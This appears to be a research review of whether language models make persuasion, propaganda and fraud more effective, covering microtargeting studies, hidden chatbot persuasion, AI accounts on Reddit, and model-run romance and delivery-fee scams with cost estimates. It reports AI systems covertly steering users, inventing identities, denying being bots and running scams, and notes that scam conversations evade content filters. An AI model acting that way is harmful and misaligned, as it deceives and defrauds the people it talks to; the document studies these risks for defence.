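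Language models have made it harder for tailored messages to outperform generic ones, because a model now writes a fairly strong generic message on the first try. When a typical campaign leaflet was dull, a version written for each reader could easily improve on it.

#### How much the sender knows

A sender who knows only a few demographic facts about each person can do little tailoring. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* tested messages that encouraged people to buy efficient light bulbs. Choosing each person's message using the 20 most useful facts about them improved the average energy score by 0.04 over sending everyone the best single message. With ten facts, the improvement was only 0.01. Tappin and colleagues needed only one trait, but a single trait like party probably predicts views on immigration far better than any single trait predicts a choice of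 light bulb.

More intimate data might help more. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing virtual-reality headsets. When the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.66 to 2.17. The sample is tiny, and the chatbot also got extra instructions to guess the person's state of mind and choose a suitable tone, which may account for some of the difference. A lone operator has no access to a stranger's pulse, only to what people post publicly and what they confide to the persona.

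#### One message or a conversation

Salvi and colleagues' result suggests that personal data helps more in a conversation, where a model can use it repeatedly. Larger studies haven't confirmed this. Personalisation also added little in the Levers study's conversations. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment around the Polish presidential election in which broad arguments worked as well as personalised ones.

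Researchers also disagree about whether conversation is more persuasive than a single message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither microtargeted nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic one, with effects of 2.5 to 4 points. The much larger Levers study found conversations with two models 41% and 52% more persuasive than a written message. Getting a reply from the target therefore seems to help an operator more than knowing the target's age and party beforehand.

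#### Attitudes or money

A fraudster needs payments, but most of these experiments measure opinions, and few experiments on tailoring have involved real money. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) comes closest. Its two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, showed people six posts asking for donations to cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 or human writers had tailored some posts to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, tailored others to the wrong kind of person, and left the rest generic.

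Good tailoring helped only in the second experiment, and bad tailoring did harm in the first. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more than the human ones in both experiments. People may think much harder about a monthly subscription than about ten cents.

Caffier and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which personalised conversations with a chatbot led to higher donations. But the comparison group talked with the chatbot about an unrelated topic, so the appeal itself, rather than the tailoring, could have raised donations.

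The California Policy Lab ran trials with larger sums at stake, sending emails, texts and recorded calls to low-income Californians who could claim tax credits and stimulus payments. The messages raised the share who claimed by between 0.14 and 2 percentage points. More precise targeting and different wording brought "minimal additional benefits". The recipients were claiming money rather than spending it, but the trials show that contacting people can matter far more than adapting the words.

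Advertising research has found a similar pattern. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people pairs of advertisements, one by a model and one by human experts, both matched to the person's personality. People chose the model's 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In a second study, with 800 people, the advertisements used broad appeals, such as expert authority or a product's popularity, and people chose the model's 59.1% of the time. Both studies compared AI with people, so they can't show whether tailored advertisements work better than generic ones. They suggest that a model's advantage over a human writer is larger in broad appeals. In an earlier version of this work, matching advertisements to openness raised people's stated intention to buy, but matching them to neuroticism did not.

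### What one point is worth

If 10,000 people see a persona's message and tailoring raises the share who do what the operator wants by one percentage point, 100 more people do it.

This could mean that 100 more people change sides. In the Levers study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the same is true here, about 40 of the 100 would still hold the new view after a month, and the gap between two candidates would close by at most 80 votes. With the measured gain of 0.43 points, 43 more people would change sides, and about 17 would still hold the new view after a month.

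Even this is generous, because the 0.43 points are a change in average agreement on a 100-point scale, which could mean that thousands of people shifted their views very slightly and nobody changed sides. The figure also comes from people who were paid to take part, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a much less favourable result from a field experiment.

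In the invented example at the start, each payer brings in $60, so 100 more payers would be worth $6,000 to the fraudster. But only two in every 10,000 viewers of that persona pay. Adding 100 payers per 10,000 viewers, a gain of one percentage point, would multiply its income by 51. No experiment suggests that tailoring can produce an increase that large.

Applying the relative gain is more realistic. The average conversation in the Levers study moved people by 9.4 points, so a gain of 0.43 points is an improvement of about 5%. The persona takes $120 from 10,000 viewers, so a 5% improvement would add $6. The 70% improvement that Tappin and colleagues found would add $84. Across the persona's full reach of 200,000 people, tailoring would add between $120 and $1,680. It is unknown whether an improvement in changing opinions would carry over to payments.

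The calculation looks different for romance fraud, where a few victims make large payments. If one viewer in 10,000 loses $20,000, a 5% improvement from tailoring is worth an average of $1,000 per 10,000 viewers. The fraudster therefore has good reason to tailor messages even if it improves results only very slightly.

Tailoring has costs too, and few researchers measure them. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) does not settle how much influence a euro buys, but takes the advertising industry's move to microtargeting as a sign that it is worth the money. But advertisers get better feedback than most propagandists do. David Rand, who worked with Tappin, told MIT News that a company selling goods can see who bought them and keep improving its targeting, while a political campaign gets much poorer information.

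A fraudster also sees who pays, but a lone operator has too few payers to learn much about whether tailoring works. Suppose the operator sends a tailored message to half of the followers and a generic one to the other half, and 1% of the generic half pay. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% improvement, to 1.05%, at the usual significance level, the operator would need about 640,000 followers in each half. Detecting even a 70% improvement would take about 4,300 in each half, which is more than the invented persona's 4,000 followers in total.

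Everyone who sees a public post sees the same words, so an operator can tailor text to individuals only in private messages, replies or paid advertisements. They therefore can't microtarget most of what a model writes for a persona.

### Choosing an audience is a different decision

All the experiments on tailoring recruited their participants first and then varied the message. This makes the comparison fair, because every group contains the same mix of people, but the experiments can't show whether the sender should have addressed a different audience, which is what an operator like Sam asks a model. A study could therefore find that tailoring adds nothing without showing whether the "conservative niche" was good advice.

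Choosing a better audience can raise income more than tailoring messages does. In the invented example, a better audience raised the share of viewers who follow from 2% to 3%. For 10,000 viewers, that means three payers instead of two and $60 more in income, ten times the gain from a 5% improvement through tailoring. A different audience may also have more money to spend or fewer rival personas competing for it, and rewording a message changes neither. The figures are assumptions, but they show why weak results for microtargeting are poor evidence that strategic advice doesn't help.

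Some experiments suggest that the audience may matter more than the wording. In the Levers study, conversations moved participants who initially disagreed by an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. That gap is more than 13 times the gain from personalisation. Harukawa found no significant average effect on partisans, and in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, none of GPT-4's messages raised support for renewable energy, which almost everyone already favoured. Tailored messages also persuaded people aged 46 or older more than they persuaded younger people.

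*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* points out that an average effect near zero can hide real effects in the groups a campaign targets. Differences between subgroups are still only hints, because people who disagree with a message have more room to move on a 100-point scale, and researchers who compare many subgroups will find some differences by chance. The people most easily persuaded in a political survey may also have no interest in buying pictures from a fake persona.

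*A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* (Madsen and Pilditch, 2018) used a simulation to study a campaign's choice of whom to contact. The campaign did better when it contacted voters who already liked its candidate than when it broadcast to everybody. But the researchers decided how the simulated voters would respond.

Choosing an audience is also partly a way of tailoring. A persona made for older conservatives already fits its readers on at least one important trait, and in Tappin and colleagues' experiment, tailoring to one trait was enough to get the full benefit. An operator who writes for a clear niche would probably gain little more by writing a separate version for each reader.

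## Whether generated content persuades outside the laboratory

An operator who writes one version of each post for a whole niche still has to write several posts a day for months. A model can improve those posts, produce more of them or reduce the effort each one takes, but only better posts directly affect whether a reader changes their mind or pays.

### Quality: propaganda in a survey

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, that tested whether a model could match working propagandists. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 write three new ones on each topic. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the original's main point, and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. They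 then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each main point, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

| What people had read | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
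| The same, using only the most persuasive of three per topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the propagandists' when it worked alone, and about as persuasive when it had a little help. The last row overstates how well an operator would do, because the researchers picked the best articles after seeing which ones had persuaded people, and an operator has to choose before knowing that.

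How much a model helps depends on what the operator would otherwise have published. Someone who could already write or steal articles as good as the originals gained no persuasive power from GPT-3, while someone who knew no English gained a lot. A current model would probably do better than GPT-3. But the 19-point rise is a poor forecast of what happens online, because everyone in the survey read the article they were given and answered questions about it straight away, and many had probably never thought about the topic before.

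### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which came out in November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla compared a laboratory-style conversation with ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 signed up. After at least four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

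- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, which means regular payments to everybody without conditions.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people kept the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

For the next eight weeks, participants could talk about anything they liked, and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The system prompt, a set of instructions that participants didn't see, instructed the chatbot to add a sentence or two for or against basic income when a conversation touched on jobs, money or taxes. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. A second model checked for arguments that looked forced and removed some of them before the participant saw the reply.

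The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into many everyday conversations. It still came up in only 3.4% of the first group's conversations. After five weeks, just a third of that group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers gave all three groups an economics news story and a list of suggested economic topics. By the end, 60% had seen a mention.

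| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion (95% interval) | One open conversation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The study rules out an average effect much above 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the single open conversation, but it can't rule out an effect close to zero. It is less precise about votes. If the question about $1,500 a month were a ballot measure, a gain of 3.7 points would still be possible, which would be enough to decide a close contest.

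Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Among people who encountered the hidden argument because of their group, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, far below 0.36. The researchers also used earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further. One likely reason is that the hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

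Participants whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as the other participants.

A company that secretly steers its own chatbot has to hide the subject, whereas a lone operator's political persona can discuss politics openly because its followers came for that. But the researchers had advantages that a lone operator would usually lack, since they paid people to come back every week and knew each person's opinion in advance. The result is best read as a measure of how much persuasion is lost when nobody has asked the audience to pay attention.

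### Why effects shrink in the field

Participants in a survey experiment have to read the message or hold the conversation, but outside the experiment people mostly talk about other things. On the researchers' platform, immigration made up 0.3% of conversations and abortion 0.04%.

Surveys also measure opinions within minutes, before the effect has faded. Velez and colleagues saw the effect fade in a pilot with the same participants. For about a week in July, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which praised social media to half of them and gave the other half a balanced account. The praise moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction to praise social media, the difference was 0.03, which could be chance.

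Finally, surveys usually leave out the opposing messages that a real campaign faces. Velez and colleagues compare their result with research on campaign advertisements by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who found small effects across 59 randomised experiments, regardless of message, sender or audience. An earlier review of 49 field experiments on campaign contact, by Kalla and David Broockman, found minimal persuasive effects in general elections. AI text therefore seems to meet the same resistance as human campaigns.

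These problems are less serious for a fraudster. It hardly matters if persuasion fades after the victim has paid, although a subscriber has to stay persuaded until the next month's payment. Fraudsters also rarely face an opposing campaign. For example, nobody was buying advertisements to warn Emily Hart's followers about her. Getting attention is still a problem, because a fraudster can't make strangers read a post either.

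### The undisclosed test on Reddit

One field experiment that used fake personas found much larger effects. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum that Olejnik also used for his test. For each post, models wrote 16 possible replies and another model ranked them in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account published the winner, usually within half an hour, and a researcher reviewed every comment.

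Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, comments that a model wrote from the post alone earned a delta 17% of the time (95% interval 12% to 23%). The rate was 18% when the model also had the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. This small difference fits the weak results for tailoring in surveys. Comments from a model trained on past delta-winning comments earned a delta 9% of the time, and human comments did so 3% of the time.

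The comparison with humans has several faults. The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped 583 of them because users later deleted them. If people tend to delete posts when nobody has convinced them, dropping those posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was, unless the team treated the human comments the same way. The team also didn't randomly assign human commenters to the same posts, and it left out any post that needed recent knowledge to answer.

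Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the AI accounts' comments and found that 43% claimed an invented identity or experience, such as a profession or a personal trauma. Most human commenters presumably told the truth about themselves, so some of the AI's advantage may have come from lying rather than from better arguments. A fair measure of uplift would compare AI personas with humans who also lie about themselves.

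People also award deltas publicly, just after asking to be persuaded, and nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted. Even if every delta marked a real change of mind, a 17% rate across 1,061 posts means about 180 changed minds in four months, compared with about 30 at the human rate. Other people reading the threads may have changed their minds too, but the team didn't measure that.

The users had not agreed to take part or to have a model guess their ethnicity and politics. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. The university's ethics committee had warned the team that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice wasn't binding, a university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university later gave the principal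 investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The backlash also made the evidence harder to check. The team decided not to publish, and the comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release don't show which method or model produced each one. The team said no user had accused its accounts of being AI. But Reddit said it had identified most of them, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, so such accounts may be harder to hide from the platform than from its users.

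### Quantity: a propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used a Russian-linked website's switch to AI as a natural experiment. The site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet. Until 20 September 2023, it copied articles from other outlets, mostly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little more than the source's name. After that date, it used GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the site accidentally published parts of its prompts, including a note that one article "favors Republicans and Trump".

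After it began using AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before the switch. Wack and colleagues left out the two slow months just before the switch; including them would have made the increase look larger. Over the eight months they studied, the site averaged about 650 articles a week. The Internet Research Agency had about 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The two operations are hard to compare, however, because rewriting other people's news is easier than inventing American personas, and nobody knows how many people worked on DC Weekly.

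Wack and colleagues also found that individual articles on the site mixed more topics. They estimated the share of each article devoted to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is a topic's share. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article covers more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. They concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics, but this measure doesn't quite show that, since a site with 28 single-topic articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. Better evidence of breadth is that AI let the site use mainstream stories, which it could now rewrite with the slant it wanted.

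Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that the site published before it switched to AI and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the author. The AI articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible with either set. The operators got more articles without a clear loss of quality. The researchers had no similar site without AI to compare it with, so something else, such as new staff, may have contributed to the increase in output.

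None of this shows that more people read DC Weekly. The site succeeded with more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts. The thousands of rewritten articles probably served to make the site look like a real news outlet. A lone operator could now produce a similar collection in a few days, but DC Weekly also belonged to a network that spread its stories through social media and outlets in several countries.

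### What a usable post costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when a model saves a propagandist money. If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w / L. Using wages and quotas from Russian operations, he put the average at 44 cents. With a model, the same person reviews posts instead of writing them:

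cost per usable post = (w / (αL) + c) / p

Here α is how many times faster reviewing is than writing, c is the price of generating one post, and p is the share of the model's posts that are good enough to use. Dividing by p accounts for the posts the reviewer rejects. If c is tiny, the model saves money whenever p is greater than 1/α. Across Musser's range of assumptions, about one in four posts had to be good enough for the model to be worth using. If three in four were good enough, the model would cut costs by about two-thirds.

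Musser was considering large state campaigns, but the formula also works for one person. The table below assumes that the operator values their time at $12 an hour, can write 15 posts or review 90 in an hour, and finds nine in ten of the model's posts usable. The persona posts ten times a day for four months, for a total of 1,200 posts. Musser used about one cent for c. Models of the same quality have become far cheaper since, so the third row assumes a hundredth of that.

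| Method | Cost per usable post | Operator's hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 80 cents | 80 | $960 |
| Model at Musser's 2023 price, with review | 16 cents | 15 | $191 |
| Model at a hundredth of that price, with review | 15 cents | 15 | $178 |
| Model at the lower price, without review | 0.01 cents | 0 | 12 cents |

If the price of text falls a hundredfold, this operator saves only $13, because nearly all the remaining cost is the value of their own time. They save much more by not reading the posts. That was risky in 2023, when DC Weekly published its own prompts, but a second model can now check the posts for a few cents more.

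A lone operator mostly saves time rather than money, since they don't pay themselves a wage. The 65 hours saved by reviewing instead of writing are valuable if the operator can spend them winning an audience or talking to followers. Musser left out the cost of maintaining fake accounts, which he thought could exceed the cost of writing. That is even more likely now that writing costs almost nothing.

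He also estimated how much AI companies could raise an operator's costs by detecting and banning them. If a freely downloadable model works 90% as well as the companies' own, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to a campaign of ten million posts, or 2.5 cents a post, because beyond that point it is cheaper for the operator to switch models.

### Ghost creators

Scripts that cost little to produce can reach a large audience when somebody knows how to distribute them. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, traced about a dozen YouTube channels on which actors posed as independent commentators, with names such as "William" and "Omar", and attacked Democratic politicians. A language model seemed to have written or helped to write their scripts, and seven of the channels used the sentence "here's the part that should stop you cold." Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content,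 counted more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments, and thought most of the commenters were probably real people.

Tani linked the channels to Virelox, a company founded by Caleb Chan, a recent University of Chicago graduate. Chan had written online that he was launching an average of two channels a day, and credited "AI + systems, heavy emphasis on the AI part". He told Tani that Virelox was an independent publisher with no political clients, and that it had more than 50 writers, editors, researchers and hosts.

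People therefore still did much of the work. Actors supplied the faces and voices, which Riddance AI thinks helped the videos avoid YouTube's AI labels. Chan had built a finance channel with more than 200,000 subscribers, so he already knew how to get YouTube to recommend a video. His company also kept a dashboard of each channel's audience. Victoria Foster's viewers were 85% American and 80% male, and 80% were over 55. Gemini recommended a similar audience to Sam, but Virelox could confirm its audience with viewing figures.

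The model probably had a modest effect on costs. One advertisement offered actors $26 a video. If writing a script took a person two hours at $12 an hour, AI would cut the combined cost of script and actor from $50 to about $26, and any further savings would have to come from the actor's fee. Digiday's *WTF is a ghost creator?* reports that marketers had been using ghost creators for years before this case, so the business model doesn't depend on AI.

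The views show that huge numbers of people will watch videos with formulaic scripts, but not that the videos changed anyone's mind. The videos could make money without persuading anyone, because advertisers pay for views. Their success was also fragile. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) reported that YouTube removed 20 channels for spam a day after Tani's article appeared.

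### More posts without an audience

Doppelganger, a Russian operation that used many social media accounts to share its articles, gained little from posting in large volume. An analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* saw at most "a handful or so of views per post". A lone operator with a new account and no followers can expect about as few views on any service that shows posts mainly to people who already follow the account. Posting ten times as much there would show more posts to the same few people, and some of them would probably unfollow the account.

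Extra posts are more useful on a service like YouTube or TikTok, which shows videos to strangers to see how they react. Suppose each video has one chance in 1,000 of taking off. An operator who posts once a day for four months has an 11% chance of at least one success, and one who posts ten times a day has a 70% chance. For someone who starts with no audience, this is the best argument that easily produced content brings real uplift.

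The calculation assumes that each video succeeds or fails independently. If the platform flags the account as spam, all 1,200 videos fail together, and posting ten times a day makes that more likely. The operator could spread the videos over many accounts, as Chan did, but would then have to build and replace them. Chan wrote that he lost 95% of his channels in January. He could start again because he had a company and knew how to make new channels grow, whereas a beginner with cheap scripts would still lack viewers.

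## Whether automated conversation makes fraud pay more

Some people who see a persona's posts write to it, and the operator has to answer them. A few stock replies may be enough to sell a $15 subscription. Romance fraud takes far more conversation, because victims rarely send large sums until they have spent weeks getting to know and trust the persona.

### How a romance-baiting scam works

Romance-baiting combines a fake relationship with a fake investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides the scam into three stages: Hook, Line and Sinker.

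In the Hook stage, workers send out many opening messages, such as texts apparently meant for someone else. They ask those who reply about their jobs, families and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor, doubtful or slow to answer. The Line stage lasts weeks or months. The worker poses as an attractive, successful person, writes often, takes an interest in the target's life and gradually brings up investing. In the Sinker stage, a senior specialist takes over and persuades the target to deposit money on a fake trading platform. The platform displays quick profits and often lets the victim withdraw a little. The specialist then presses for larger deposits, and invents fees when the victim tries to get the money out.

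Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers and 30 were senior people, including team leaders and money launderers. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked only on the Hook and Line stages. Almost all of that work is text, and much of it follows a script. One Malaysian survivor described copying and pasting from prepared dialogues. The 87% figure comes from one division, but 127 of the 145 insiders described the same kind of handover to senior staff.

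Gressel and colleagues conclude that conversation is the part of the scam AI can most easily take over. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, suggest that models' ability to build trust over days or weeks may be a bigger concern than the single emails they tested.

The staffing figures also imply a limit on how many more victims the same staff could handle. If a model did all the work of the 87%, and the work of the other 13% still grew with the number of victims, they could handle at most 1 / 0.13, or about 7.7, times as many. A lone operator faces a similar limit, since they have to close each deal, run the fake platform and move the money themselves. Their limit is looser in one respect, because some of the 13% manage other workers and a lone operator has none to manage.

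None of the 34 compound insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards described a model running the whole Line stage by itself. All of them said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to polish messages, translate them or draft replies from the chat history. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through its programming interface. That obstacle doesn't apply to a lone operator, who has no captive workers and would otherwise have to type every message.

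### The seven-day study

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the Line stage. They recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university and related networks. Four took part in a pilot, and ten of the other 32 dropped out, leaving 22. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would talk with two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One of the two was actually an AI agent. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day talking with each, using only text.

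The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training. Both kinds of partner followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and GPT-4o summarised earlier days so the agent could refer back to them. Other software split long replies into short messages, added typos and delays, and restarted the conversation after a long silence. On the fourth day, the agent claimed to be ill to win sympathy.

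On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent had been talking since the fifth day about helping a friend improve a productivity app, and now asked the participant to download and review it. The human partner recommended a puzzle app. About 46% of participants installed the agent's app and 18% installed the human's.

Participants also rated their trust in each partner by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a five-point scale. The agent scored higher on every measure.

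| Measure | Example of what it asked | P-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Could you confide in this partner? | 0.004 |
| Connection | Did talking to them make you feel less lonely? | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Would they keep a promise? | 0.076 |
| Trust online | Were you comfortable sharing personal details? | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | Average of the scales | 0.007 |

Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, and one called its company "almost addictive". When the agent forgot a participant's name, an apology for being forgetful satisfied them. Some people suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all convinced themselves otherwise. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants guessed which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight. Their success also suggests that the two partners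 wrote quite differently, and that the deception might fail more often with people who expect chatbots.

#### How much 22 people can show

The two percentages correspond to about ten and four people. For a sample of 22, the 95% intervals are 27% to 65% for ten people and 7% to 39% for four, so they overlap.

Everyone received both requests, so the better test looks at people who installed only one of the apps. The result depends on how many installed both, which can't be worked out from the percentages. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, then six people installed only the agent's app and nobody installed only the human's. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, the split was ten to four, which would happen by chance about 18% of the time. In the first case, the true gap could be roughly 9 to 46 percentage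 points in the agent's favour. In the second, it could be anywhere from 4 points in the human's favour to 59 in the agent's.

The requests also differed in ways unrelated to AI. Some people want a productivity app but have no interest in puzzles, and the agent had spent two days preparing its request. The human partners had never run a scam, and the researchers think a real syndicate's workers would do better. Their inexperience matters less for judging how much a model helps a lone operator, who without one would probably also be an amateur working between other jobs.

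#### Installing an app and sending money

Participants had good reason to think the app was safe, because the partners who asked them to install it had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which a university had vouched for. Installing a free app takes a minute, and the participant can delete it afterwards. Someone asked to give a stranger $5,000 has much more to lose, and may talk to a relative or a bank first.

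The extra installs might not have led to any extra payments. If only two of the 22 participants would have sent money, and would have sent it to either partner, the agent's six extra installs would have earned a scammer nothing more. Gressel and colleagues say their 46% reflects "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss". In a real scam, a human specialist would also have taken over before anyone asked for money.

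The study also didn't measure how many targets would reply to a first message. Most people never reply to a text from a stranger, but all the participants had already agreed to talk for 15 minutes a day.

#### Safeguards against a friendly stranger

The researchers gave the agent's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times apiece. All 300 answers kept up the pretence of being human. The researchers then generated 250 romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three companies' content filters. Some filters flagged a few messages, all by mistake, such as marking an affectionate joke as harassment. One filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of fake tax scams, which contain obvious threats. The early stages of a romance scam contain no such threats, so a lone operator may not need special skill to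 get past these filters.

### What a conversation costs

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether models would run a simpler scam from the first message to the payment. Squire prompted ten models to play a Facebook Marketplace seller who offers free patio furniture but asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, or $35 up front if the buyer hesitates. The furniture never arrives. A second copy of the same model played the buyer. The prompt described the sales method without using the word "scam".

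The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Grok always refused to play the seller. Claude Opus usually agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which made the scam harmless. Buyers who wanted proof of the seller's identity paid in only 21% of the conversations that the seller's model did not refuse. Kimi, an open-weight Chinese model, gave an invented phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

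These success rates are weak evidence of how people would respond, because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture and told they were in a simulation. The cost of running both sides is more informative. It was $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents per conversation.

Suppose a person spends five minutes typing each conversation and values their time at $12 an hour. Each conversation costs them $1, so with a $35 fee they break even if about one buyer in 35 pays. With a model, each conversation costs 1.5 cents, and the break-even rate falls to about one in 2,300. Automation can therefore make it profitable to talk to people who almost never pay. The calculation leaves out the listing, the accounts and the work of moving the money, which Squire also left out.

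Longer conversations are affordable too. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes 37 AI personas that pose as victims and keep real scammers talking. The model behind them cost $72.61 a month, and a lone operator could run something similar for about as much.

### A dating app network with 4,700 AI personas

The China-based app studio described earlier automated conversation on a far larger scale. Its 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and Anthropic reports that Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages in that time. That is about 94 messages per person, or six to seven a day. The true average is probably lower, because 25,000 is a minimum.

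If a person spent one minute on each message, the same output would take about 39,000 hours, or almost 500 people typing full time for the two weeks.

The studio hired gig workers for video calls and follow-backs, and they made up about a quarter of the profiles in the feed that users swiped through. If that share also held for all profiles, the studio had nearly 1,600 workers. It paid them for each message, call and follow. A smaller model generated three replies at a time for them to choose from, so a user who reached a real person could still get machine-written messages.

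Users of these apps paid for the conversation itself, whereas in a romance-baiting scam the conversation prepares the victim for a later payment. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and could buy coins to get more, so a persona could earn money by keeping someone talking, without asking for any. The software also invented likes and profile visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

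Anthropic gives no figures for the studio's earnings. A useful estimate would require the share of users who bought coins, how much they spent, how many got refunds, and what the studio paid for advertising and workers. It would also require comparing users matched with an AI to similar users matched with a worker. The studio could probably have made that comparison from its own records, since the same feed contained both, although the workers also had AI help.

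A lone operator could copy the studio's automated conversation fairly easily. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, even with some users who disclosed serious illness. But one person could not easily copy the studio's 20 apps or its pool of workers, and would have to find targets on someone else's dating service, which might ban the account.

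At the studio's rate, 100 targets would need about 670 messages a day. Typing them would take one person 11 hours, so an operator working eight-hour days could manage about 70 targets. If a model wrote the messages, the limit would instead be how many people respond. The operator would still have to handle requests for video calls. Scam compounds already use face-swapping software for short calls, but someone has to sit in front of the camera.

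### Scams that combine models with staff

Operators who can't build a chat system can rent one. Anthropic (2025) reported on a Telegram bot, marketed to romance scammers, that had more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ" (emotionally intelligent) model. Users could ask it to write compliments for a target, improve a profile picture or write messages for people in the United States, Japan or Korea.

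The bot's popularity suggests that scammers found it useful, but not that it made them more money. The monthly user count may include people who tried it once, and one scammer may have several accounts. The bot helped people write replies rather than holding the conversation for them, so it spared them thinking and translation but saved little time at the keyboard.

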